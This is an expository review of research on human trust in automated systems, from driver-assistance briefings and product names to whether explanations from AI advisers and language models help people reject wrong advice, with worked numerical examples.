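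### Briefings that shift trust and briefings that improve calibration

A dealer's general praise or warning about a car shifts a driver's trust in everything the car does, so it brings that trust closer to the car's real abilities only by luck. A specific statement such as "It brakes for the car in front but doesn't detect animals" is more useful, because it can raise the driver's trust on a busy motorway and lower it on a forest road. Khastgir and colleagues examined this kind of briefing in 2018, in work on teaching drivers a system's true capabilities.

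In a road study, Walker and colleagues used trust ratings to measure an improvement of this kind. They asked 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry, none of whom had ever been in a Level 2 car, how far they trusted such cars in twelve situations, from 1 (no trust that the car can handle it) to 5 (full trust). The employees then drove one for about twenty minutes, also rode as passengers, and answered the same questions again.

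| Situation | Trust before | Trust after | Could the cars cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance on a motorway | 4.21 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Curve on a motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | Not always |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | With difficulty |
| Deer crossing the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | No |

Trust rose in situations the cars handled well and fell in those they handled poorly. The gap in ratings between ordinary motorway driving and the deer widened from 1.52 to 2.42 points, so people distinguished better between the two situations. The speech therefore did more than make everyone warier, which would have lowered all four ratings and left the gap unchanged. Some overtrust remained, since the average rating for the deer was well above 1 even though none of the cars could detect one.

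Walker and colleagues attribute the change to experience on the road, but nobody in the study encountered a deer or drove through heavy rain. Participants may have inferred that a car that strays out of its lane in a curve would struggle in other situations too. But an expert in the front passenger seat also explained how the car worked, and these explanations may account for part of the change. A comparison group that drove with a silent expert would have shown how much each contributed. The expert also prompted participants to use the automation, so the study doesn't show whether they would have chosen to use it themselves.

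A driver can use a system well without trusting it much. Walker and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Rajaonah and colleagues with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. When a truck was about to cut in, some drivers braked early and others waited until it was in their lane. Those who braked early reported high trust in their cooperation with the cruise control, but not in the cruise control itself. They apparently knew when to step in, which a single rating of trust in the system would not have shown.

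Drivers form their idea of how a system works, which researchers call a mental model, partly from descriptions. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied how a first description affects this model over time. They gave each of 51 drivers one of three descriptions of an adaptive cruise control system. One was realistic and covered all potential failures, another was idealised and left them out, and the third was wrong.

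Experience can correct mistaken ideas about a system. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on in-vehicle automation, reports that incorrect and incomplete mental models converged as drivers gained experience. But the initial model had a lasting influence on learning, trust and acceptance, and on drivers' awareness of potentially critical situations. Two drivers may therefore end up with much the same idea of what the car can do but differ in how they learned it and in how much they trust and accept the system.

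Experience probably corrects some of the mistaken beliefs a driver gets from a system's description faster than others. She learns of a failure the description left out the first time it happens, which may be dangerous. To discover that a described failure never occurs, she has to notice that something isn't happening. If she has read that the cruise control loses the car ahead in fog, for example, she can't check this on sunny journeys, however many she makes. An invented failure is usually less dangerous than an omitted one, but it may keep her from using the system in conditions it can handle.

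### Brands and product names

Nearly all drivers know who made their car, though many will never read a description of its automated system. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019) tested how much the maker's reputation affects trust. They introduced 519 people online to a Level 3 system. Participants saw a car brand with a below-average, average or above-average reputation, and a one-page report of an imaginary test that showed the system to be either more reliable or less reliable.

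Both the brand and the reliability report affected trust. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition, gave the report more weight than others did. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, which, like the heuristic-systematic model, distinguishes persuasion through careful thought from persuasion through simple cues. Nobody in this study drove or chose whether to hand over control.

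Drivers have some reason to go by the brand, because a careful manufacturer may well build better automation, but the brand is a poor guide to what a particular car can do. The 2016 Volvo models in the road study could not detect pedestrians or cyclists, while the next version of the same system could. A driver who moved from one model year to the next would have had good reason to change what she trusted the car to do, even though the brand was the same.

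A product name can be more specific. The cars in the road study had broadly similar Level 2 functions, which Tesla sold as Autopilot, Mercedes as Drive Pilot and Volvo as Pilot Assist. Autopilot and Drive Pilot would change lanes when the driver prompted them, but Pilot Assist would not, and only Autopilot could detect pedestrians. Buyers could not have worked out these differences from the names.

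Other names are a little more informative. Walker and colleagues mention BMW's Traffic Jam Assistant among the Level 2 systems of the time. Its name indicates where the system is meant to work and that the driver is still in charge, while "Autopilot" indicates neither. Toyota's Automated Driving Highway Assistant has a name that indicates the place but is ambiguous about the driver's role, since "automated driving" suggests that she can relax and "assistant" suggests that she can't. Misunderstanding that role is more serious at Level 2 than at Level 3, because a Level 2 car relies on the driver to notice that something is wrong.

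Walker and colleagues found that people overestimated Level 2 cars before driving one, but didn't test whether the cars' names caused this. Participants first rated such cars in general, then drove or rode in two of the models. An experimenter could isolate the effect of a name by describing the same car to everyone, varying only its name, and recording in a simulator whether drivers keep their eyes on the road. Such an effect is plausible, since Körber and colleagues found that changing the introduction altered where people looked. A name contains much less information than an introduction, so its effect may well be smaller, although the driver sees the name every time she switches the system on.

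### Human-like descriptions and the label "trustworthy"

Advertisements and news reports often describe software as if it had a mind, and critics worry that this leads people to trust it too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two recommender systems or two online health services, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. In the human-like version, the product might "decide" or "believe" things, "monitor" or "choose" as if it had intentions, have "neurons", or "tell" its users something. They left such language out of the other version.

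Each participant saw all eight pairs of products. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. Depending on their group, participants said which product they would rather trust for their own use, which they thought would give users better output, or both.

Randomly assigning the descriptions accounts for the possibility that people prefer one product. Suppose 80% of people choose product A when it has the human-like description and 70% choose it when it has the plain one. In the second case, product B has the human-like description, and the other 30% choose it. If the two groups are equal in size, 55% of people overall choose the product with the human-like description. If the wording had no effect, this figure would be 50%, however popular A was.

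Inie and colleagues found no overall preference for the human-like descriptions. About 640 people answered each question for eight pairs, so even a 52% to 48% split would very likely have been detected if the choices were roughly independent. Human-like language in general therefore had little or no effect on these choices.

But this average may hide opposite effects. The combination of product type and type of human-like language seemed to matter more than human-like language alone. For instance, if "decides" makes a film recommender sound clever and a medical service sound reckless, the two effects could cancel out. Of the personal characteristics they examined, including education and computer knowledge, only age was associated with a preference for one kind of description.

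Participants also had to choose one product from each pair even if they trusted neither, and some explained their choice as the lesser of two evils. These choices show which description people prefer, but not whether they would use either product. Because the products did not exist, nobody could rely on them.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), Dorsch and Deroy tested whether the choice between these two words makes any difference to the public. Some philosophers object to calling AI "trustworthy" because they think only a being with goodwill or a sense of right and wrong can deserve trust. They prefer to call a machine "reliable", which means only that it performs as expected.

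In an online study, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people a text about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants first read a definition attributed to AI experts, then three short stories about systems that help a driver plan, park or steer. The stories were the same for both groups except for the label and related words.

The label did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the AI or held it accountable, or how confident they would feel driving with it. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.42 with "trustworthy" and 3.50 with "reliable", and the 95% confidence interval puts any increase from "trustworthy" at no more than 0.04 points. A manufacturer would therefore probably gain little driver confidence by choosing "trustworthy" over "reliable".

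Participants then answered eight questions about accepting the technology. Those who had read about trustworthy AI agreed more strongly that it would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048) and that such systems care about people's well-being (p = 0.003). The result for ease of learning is weak, because with eight questions, one p-value just under 0.05 can easily arise by chance. The result for well-being is stronger, but some participants may have repeated what they had just read. As Dorsch and Deroy point out, the definition stated that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

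Using the label "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" had no significant effect on whether people intended to use automotive AI (p = 0.60), although it could still have raised or lowered this intention modestly. Because both groups read a favourable word, the comparison can't show what either label does compared with no label.

Even if the label doesn't make people more willing to use such a car, it could affect those who already have one. A driver who believes her car cares about her well-being may be less inclined to watch the road. Dorsch and Deroy asked only for opinions, so testing this would take an experiment that records where drivers look, as Körber and colleagues did with their two introductions.

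## What happens when users are told how a machine works, why it acts or why it errs?

Unlike a label such as "trustworthy", an explanation can help a driver work out where her car is likely to fail. In the driving simulator, a warning about large white surfaces seemed to protect drivers' trust when the car suddenly stopped. But an explanation can also make a bad machine's mistakes sound excusable. Older experiments in which students searched for a hidden soldier provided evidence of both effects.

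### The camouflaged soldier

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether each slide of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave them its own answer.

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe earlier experiments in which they showed students about 200 slides for three quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained one soldier. In one experiment, the students learned that the aid was a program that scanned each picture for contrasts that might indicate a person. The program displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

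Many students refused to rely on a better aid even when money was at stake. In some of the earlier experiments, they gave their own answer to each slide before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students who had just learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers. Asked why, 23% of the participants in one experiment wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

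However, choosing their own answers over the aid's cost the students little. If a student was wrong on 20% of slides and the aid on 10%, she could expect to earn $4.00 with her own answers and $4.50 with the aid's. Some students may have been happy to give up 50 cents to rely on their own judgment.

The results were very different when students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Their error rate was 27% on slides where the aid was wrong and 13% where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that these students were more likely to over-rely on the aid than to neglect it. But if an aid has any influence, people will make more errors where it is wrong, even when they are right to follow it. A student who always followed an aid that was right 90% of the time would be wrong on every slide where the aid was wrong and on no others. By this measure, she would be relying on it far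 too much, yet her overall error rate would be 10%, lower than the 13% these students averaged on slides where the aid was right.

In the 2003 studies, students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had received an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

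Like the warning about white surfaces, this explanation was about the aid in general. Someone who knows that a program looks for contrasts can see why it might mistake a dark shadow for a person. Without such an explanation, a false alarm on an empty hillside may make the program seem broken.

The explanation improved calibration when the aid was reliable, because it kept people from distrusting an aid that deserved their trust, but it made calibration worse when the aid was poor. Whether it helped therefore depended on how often the aid was wrong, which the explanation didn't cover.

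### How much a failure should count

The scheme in which users count successes and failures shows how an explanation can do both. Suppose that a machine is right a share r of the time and that a user gives each failure w times as much weight as a success. Her belief about its accuracy will then settle at:

r / (r + w × (1 − r))

If w is 1, she arrives at the correct figure. A higher w makes her too harsh on the machine, and a lower one makes her too lenient. An explanation that makes failures seem less alarming lowers w.

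Suppose the dispatcher picks the best route 80% of the time and knows it. She may get a planner that is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and she uses it if she thinks it is more accurate than she is.

| Weight of a failure | Belief about the 90% planner | Belief about the 60% planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 27% | Uses neither |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | Uses only the good one |
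| 1/4 | 97% | 86% | Uses either |

If she starts with a weight of 4, an explanation that reduces it to 1 gives her the right view of both planners. One that reduces it to 0.25 makes her overtrust both. She then gains ten percentage points if she has the good planner, because she now uses it, but loses twenty if she has the poor one. Across many depots, such an explanation would do more good than harm only if good planners were more than twice as common as poor ones.

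In the 2003 studies, students relied more on the aid even when trust was unwarranted, so the explanation seems to have made them too lenient towards poor aids. Giving users the aid's error rate along with the explanation might prevent this, although earlier experiments suggest that they may give the error rate too little weight.

### Using an explanation to predict failures

An explanation is most useful when it helps people tell which cases to doubt. Suppose the planner is right on 80% of journeys, and a quarter of all journeys cross the river. Its maker explains that the planner has outdated information about the bridges. If all of its mistakes are on journeys across the river, it gets 80% of those wrong and none of the others:

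0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 0% = 20%

A dispatcher who is right 70% of the time on any journey would do best to plan river crossings herself and leave other journeys to the planner. She would then be right 92.5% of the time, compared with 80% if she always used the planner.

Like a specific briefing about a car, this explanation should change how much she trusts the planner in particular cases, but not her overall trust, because the planner is still right 80% of the time. If her overall trust rose, she might have taken the explanation as an excuse.

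In the 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues describe a model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman that fits this kind of explanation well. In this model, trust is the probability that a system will be reliable in a given situation. To test this idea in the soldier task, researchers could tell participants that shadows confuse the aid, then compare their responses to slides with and without strong shadows. If participants used the explanation well, they would overrule the aid more often on slides with strong shadows and follow it more often on the others. If they relied on it more on both kinds of slide, they would only have become more lenient.

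### Showing users the algorithm

A maker can also show users how a machine arrives at each suggestion, good or bad. Oduor (2006) tested this in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* with 90 psychology students who played the mayor of a simulated San Francisco. They had to keep the population as healthy as possible while spending little money, and the highest scorers entered a draw for a prize worth $100.

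An automated aid checked the city every second for problems and suggested fixes, such as adding a building or changing a tax rate. Each suggestion stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. Some students saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the aid's reasoning, either as text or as a diagram. The diagram used arrows to connect parts of the city and colours to show what to increase or reduce. Students in a pilot test couldn't understand the diagram alone, so Oduor added the written suggestion to it.

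The aid had a 75% chance of picking a good suggestion in half of the groups and a 25% chance in the other half. The screen also showed how many errors the aid had made and what percentage of its suggestions had been correct, so the students could judge its performance directly, whether or not they understood its reasoning.

Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after ten minutes of practice, during which the aid made no errors, and again after ten minutes of the main task. The questionnaire measured perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

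The way the aid presented its reasoning affected only two of these:

- **Understandability** fell by 0.49 points without the algorithm and by 0.40 with the diagram, but by only 0.05 with the text.
- **Personal attachment** fell by 0.59 points without the algorithm and by 0.47 with the text, but by only 0.13 with the diagram.

Oduor concludes that showing the algorithm as either text or a diagram affected trust, but these results only partly support that. Compared with showing no algorithm, the text improved only understandability and the diagram only attachment. Neither significantly changed how reliable or competent the students thought the aid was, or how much faith they had in it. The evidence for the two effects is also only moderately convincing, since the p-values were about 0.03 and 0.02 and testing five measures raised the odds of a significant result by chance.

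The aid's actual reliability had a surprisingly small effect. Perceived reliability fell by 0.64 points in the groups with the poor aid and 0.34 in those with the good one, a difference that just reached significance (p = 0.05). But the groups' ratings already differed at the start. The table shows average perceived reliability after practice and halfway through the main task.

| Form of the algorithm | 25% chance of a good suggestion | 75% chance of a good suggestion |
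|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 3.26, then 2.41 | 3.32, then 2.84 |
| Text | 3.59, then 3.07 | 3.04, then 2.80 |
| Diagram | 3.29, then 2.75 | 3.05, then 2.76 |

After practice, the students who were about to get the poor aid rated the aid 0.24 points higher on average than the others did. Reliability could not have caused this difference, because the aid had been perfect for everyone so far. Halfway through the main task, the average ratings were 2.74 for the poor aid and 2.80 for the good one. Most of the apparent effect of reliability therefore came from the different starting points.

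By then, each student had seen about 20 suggestions. The good aid would have been right about 15 times and the poor one about 5 times, and the screen displayed the percentage throughout. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the final difference in ratings runs from about −0.2 to 0.3 points, so the students distinguished poorly between the two aids. Perhaps the flawless practice session had led them to expect perfection, so both aids disappointed them. Oduor notes that people have unrealistically high expectations of automation.

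Students who had a poor aid and read its reasoning as text gave the highest reliability rating halfway through. This fits the finding in the soldier studies that an explanation can raise trust in a machine that doesn't deserve it. The evidence is weak, though, because these students had also given the highest rating after practice, and Oduor found no significant interaction between reliability and the form of the algorithm.

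Oduor also concludes that perceived reliability directly influenced trust. But perceived reliability is one of the five parts of the questionnaire that measured trust, so the two would be correlated to some extent anyway. She reports that both reliability and the presentation of the algorithm affected how well the students managed the city. An experimenter who wants to know whether explanations make reliance more appropriate should measure separately how often people follow good suggestions and how often they reject bad ones, because a higher score could come from either, or from a better understanding of how the city works.

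### Machines that give reasons while they act

The mayor could ignore a suggestion, but a self-driving car or a robot may act before anyone has approved it. Explanations matter more as people hand over more of the task. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, distinguish three ways to delegate to a robot. A person can give it single commands such as "turn left", tell it to follow a set procedure, or give it only a goal. If the dispatcher tells a self-driving car only to reach the hospital within ten minutes, it may take a route she wouldn't have chosen, and she can't easily tell whether it has found a shortcut or made a mistake.

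In 2015, Koo and colleagues compared messages that describe what a car is doing ("braking") with messages that give the reason ("cyclist ahead"). The reason is usually more useful to a driver who has already felt the car brake, because it tells her what to look for. Research on robots that behave unexpectedly supports giving reasons. Kox and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that gave the reason for an event limited the loss of trust more than the other kinds tested.

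Timing also matters. In a study of automated driving that Kox and colleagues cite, explanations strengthened trust when they came before an event rather than after it. One likely reason is that an early message prevents surprise. It also lets the driver test the car. If she hears "slowing for roadworks" and the roadworks then appear, she has good evidence that the car detected them. If they don't appear, she knows something is wrong. She learns much less about what the car can detect if the message comes after the car has slowed and she has seen the roadworks.

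An early explanation can raise drivers' trust and also help them match it to the system's reliability, provided that they check the explanation. An experiment could test whether drivers do this by including some false early explanations. If trust rose as much after false explanations as after true ones, the explanations would be reassuring drivers without informing them.

Kox and colleagues tested explanations in a virtual military mission. The 82 participants worked with a robot and first learned how the team was supposed to reach its goal. During the mission, the robot left the planned path. It gave some participants regular updates on what it was doing and why, but did not explain the change to others. The new path led to a better result than the original plan for some participants and a worse one for others.

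Trust fell when the robot left the path without explaining itself but remained stable when it explained. The explanations did not increase the workload participants reported, but the study had only about 41 people in each condition and could easily have missed an increase of less than about 0.6 standard deviations.

The updates described the robot's actions and gave the reasons for them, so the experiment can't show which of the two kept trust stable. Frequent contact may also have helped, whatever the messages contained. An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing robots that send equally frequent messages with and without reasons.

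Workload matters because explanations take time to read. Oduor estimated that her participants would need about 10 seconds to read the aid's text or interpret its diagram. At that rate, a dispatcher who checked the reasons for 60 routes an hour would spend ten minutes of it reading. If she can plot a route by hand in 30 seconds, the reading uses up a third of the time the planner saves her. She would do better to read explanations only when the planner does something unusual, provided she can recognise those cases.

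People may also be less likely to take over from a machine when they know what it is doing. Kox and colleagues cite research in which feedback delayed or prevented unnecessary takeovers. This is useful if the machine is working well. But the same feedback could delay a driver who needs to take over, so experiments should include both situations.

### Did the robot deserve the trust it kept?

A robot can be right to leave its planned path even if it then fails. Suppose the planned path has a 70% chance of success and the robot switches to one with an 80% chance. The switch improves its odds, but it will still fail one time in five. Someone who sees only the switch and the failure may conclude that the robot is unreliable. If she knows the odds on both paths, she can tell whether the robot chose badly or was unlucky.

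Even when judging other humans, people tend to think a decision was better reasoned if it happened to turn out well, an error psychologists call outcome bias. A true explanation can help correct this error. When it does, someone who still trusts a robot after one failure isn't being too lenient.

Kox and colleagues found that the mission's result had a similar effect on trust whether or not the robot had explained itself. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the explanations did not make people ignore a bad outcome. However, with only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference. It also can't show whether the robot deserved the trust it kept, because the experimenters decided how the mission would end regardless of whether the robot had made a good decision.

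People's preferences are an even less reliable guide. Kox and colleagues describe a study in which participants preferred an expressive robot that made mistakes to a more efficient one. That preference may be reasonable for a home companion, which is partly meant to be pleasant company, but it would be a bad basis for choosing a robot that guides people out of a burning building.

Research on trust repair examines how a machine can regain trust after a clear failure. The machine can explain the failure, and it can also express regret. Earlier work by Esther Kox on teams of people and artificial agents examined both. A dispatcher who reads "Sorry, that route was slow" learns only that the route planner has registered the mistake. An explanation such as "The bridge data were three hours old" helps her see when to expect another mistake and perhaps how to prevent it. A person's regret may be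 a sign that he will try harder next time, but a planner that displays an apology will plot the next route exactly as before unless something else about it has changed.

An explanation's power to justify renewed trust depends on whether it is true and whether the cause of the failures has been fixed. If the maker has fixed the bridge data, the dispatcher has good reason to give the old failures less weight. If the cause is still there, she should expect the same failures, though she is now better able to avoid them. If the explanation is false, the real fault may still cause failures even when she avoids the bridges.

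A user can check some explanations against later failures. Suppose the maker of a route planner blames a slow route on a data fault that occurs on one day in a hundred. A fault that rare would occur on three or more days in the same week only about once in 30,000 weeks. So if the planner gives the same explanation on three days in one week, either the fault is far more common than the maker claimed or the explanation is wrong.

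## Do explanations attached to AI advice help people reject the advice that is wrong?

A dispatcher can tell that a maker's excuse for a failure is false when the same failure recurs three times in a week. She has less evidence when an AI adviser explains a single answer and she must accept or reject that answer at once. Many researchers hoped the explanation alone would let her judge the answer, because a sound explanation would persuade her and a weak one would make her wary.

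Experimenters have tested whether explanations help people reject wrong AI advice in tasks involving product reviews, flats, meals, mazes and chatbot answers. Explanations often led people to accept more advice, including more of the wrong advice. They helped people reject wrong advice mainly when the mistake was easy to see in the explanation.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

In a hypothetical experiment, people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. One group sees only the advice, and the other also sees explanations.

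| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% (68 of 80) | 92% (73.6 of 80) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% (10 of 20) | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Gap between the two rates | 35 points | 27 points |
| Questions answered correctly | 78 | 80.6 |

When a question has only two possible answers, people are right whenever they accept right advice or reject wrong advice. That gives 68 + 10 = 78 correct answers without explanations and 73.6 + 7 = 80.6 with them. With explanations, people gain 5.6 correct answers by accepting more right advice and lose 3 by accepting more wrong advice.

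The net gain depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right only 60% of the time and people accepted advice at the same rates, accuracy would fall from 71% to 69.2%. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 68% of the time.

Judged by the odds of acceptance, explanations seem to have made people readier to accept any advice and hardly changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong. The odds of accepting right advice rose from 5.7 to 11.5, and the odds of accepting wrong advice rose from 1 to 1.9, so both roughly doubled. The shrinking gap between the acceptance rates suggests that people became worse at telling the two apart. That is a little harsh, because they already accepted 85% of the right advice, which left little room for an increase.

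By either measure, the explanations did not help anyone spot mistakes. Accuracy alone would make them look successful, even though people could have scored 80 by accepting all the advice.

### Reviews, flats and meals

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the early studies where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI was better at the task than the people it advised. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve their results, whether or not they understand the advice.

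Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer to the logic question.

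People with the AI's help did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results compared with showing only the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's confidence and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

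The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

They also tried showing people an argument against the AI's answer when its confidence was low. This applied to 25 of the 50 reviews, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. People agreed with the AI less often on those 25 reviews, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The AI was right on 18 of the 25, so a participant who rejected its answer whenever a counterargument appeared would have corrected seven mistakes and made 18 new ones.

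An explanation can also show the entire calculation behind a prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats with help from a simple formula. Some participants could see the formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the price it produced. The predictions were the same for everyone.

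People who saw a short version of the formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The last flats in the test had unusual layouts, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced these flats far too high, because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula made smaller corrections to at least one of these prices than people who couldn't. The published statistics imply a modest effect of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

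Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that participants overlooked the strange layout because they were so busy with the numbers. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula did no detectable harm. In the fourth, seeing the formula made no significant difference among participants who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

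A rough direct comparison supports the effect of the warning for one of the two unusual flats in that experiment, where it reduced the harm by about 2.6 standard errors, but the reduction for the other flat was only 1.3. Besides clearing up an overload of numbers, the warning identified the flats that deserved suspicion. A dispatcher would benefit from such a warning too, but someone would first have to build a system that recognises unusual cases.

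*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested whether people reject more wrong advice when they have to think before seeing it. Its 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

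| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Advice and explanation after a delay or extra step | 67% | 27% | 57% |

(The first column is a rough calculation from the other two.)

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Delaying the advice closed about half of that gap but slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely changed.

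People who rejected the AI's answer could still be wrong, because they had about ten ingredients to choose from. Of the people who saw wrong advice immediately, 64% followed it and 27% rejected it but picked another wrong ingredient.

The experiment shows that people can defer heavily to advice that comes with an explanation, and that making them think first reduces this. It does not show that the explanations misled people, because everyone who saw advice also saw an explanation. The AI's suggestions might have misled them just as much on their own.

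### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance, which here means accepting wrong advice, is partly a choice, whereas some earlier researchers had attributed it to mental bias or a general dislike of effort. People can accept the advice, check it or do the task themselves, and they weigh the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to them. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

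In an invented example, the planner is wrong on 20% of routes, and following a wrong route wastes ten minutes of the dispatcher's time. Routes she plots herself are always right, and plotting takes one minute for an easy route and four minutes for a hard one. With an explanation, she can check an easy route in 15 seconds and a hard one in a minute, and she plots the route herself if she finds a mistake. Without an explanation, she can check a route only by plotting it. The table shows the average time each option takes, in minutes.

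| | Accept unchecked | Plot it herself | Check with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy route | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Hard route | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

On easy routes, the explanation saves her time but prevents no mistakes, since she would otherwise plot the route herself. On hard routes, the explanation makes it worthwhile for her to check the planner's suggestion instead of just accepting it. But if checking the explanation took her more than 1.2 minutes, she would go back to accepting hard routes unchecked.

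Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with mazes, in which participants had to find which of four exits a path led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no detectable difference in the small or medium ones. The researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much effort.

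The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants read the path as a list of turns ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information as the highlighted path but took much more work to use, because they had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Each of them saw only three wrong answers, so even if those decisions were independent, the true rate of accepting them could be as high as 8%. More importantly, the system could mark the mistake only because it had information that the path was illegal. If a planner could detect its own mistakes this reliably, its maker would do better to stop it from suggesting those routes.

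People may also reject more wrong advice when a right answer is worth more to them. In an experiment with 114 people solving large mazes, a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than a bonus of one cent did. The advice was wrong about a fifth of the time, so catching every mistake was worth roughly ten cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. The ten-cent bonus in the speed-dating experiments made no detectable difference, perhaps because participants had no good way to check whether two strangers would want to meet again.

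In a final experiment with 76 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues used a series of choices between rewards to estimate how much participants valued explanations. Participants valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

This account helps explain the earlier disappointing results. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighting a few positive words would not have saved them much time. A negative review can also contain those words. When the AI highlights a path through a wall, people can see that its answer is wrong, but a highlighted "delicious" doesn't prove that a review is positive.

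The maze is therefore a favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that anyone could recognise. The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance under these conditions, but not how often real AI advisers meet those conditions.

### Explanations from language models

A language model usually gives reasons without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) note that these reasons describe why the answer is supposed to be correct, and may not reflect how the model arrived at it. A model can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so the reasons are weak evidence that the answer is right.

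Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants treated contradictions as a warning and looked for sources they could check. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an invented model called Theta, whose responses had been prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

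Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources therefore helped people tell the two apart, which explanations in general did not. A link makes an answer easier to check because it gives the reader something outside the model to compare it with. The benefit depends on whether the source is real and whether people use it. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines gave inaccurate sources, and a study in which participants rarely clicked on links.

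Some explanations did help people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with no explanation. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the right answer. But there were only three such cases, and the contradictions had arisen naturally, so those answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons too.

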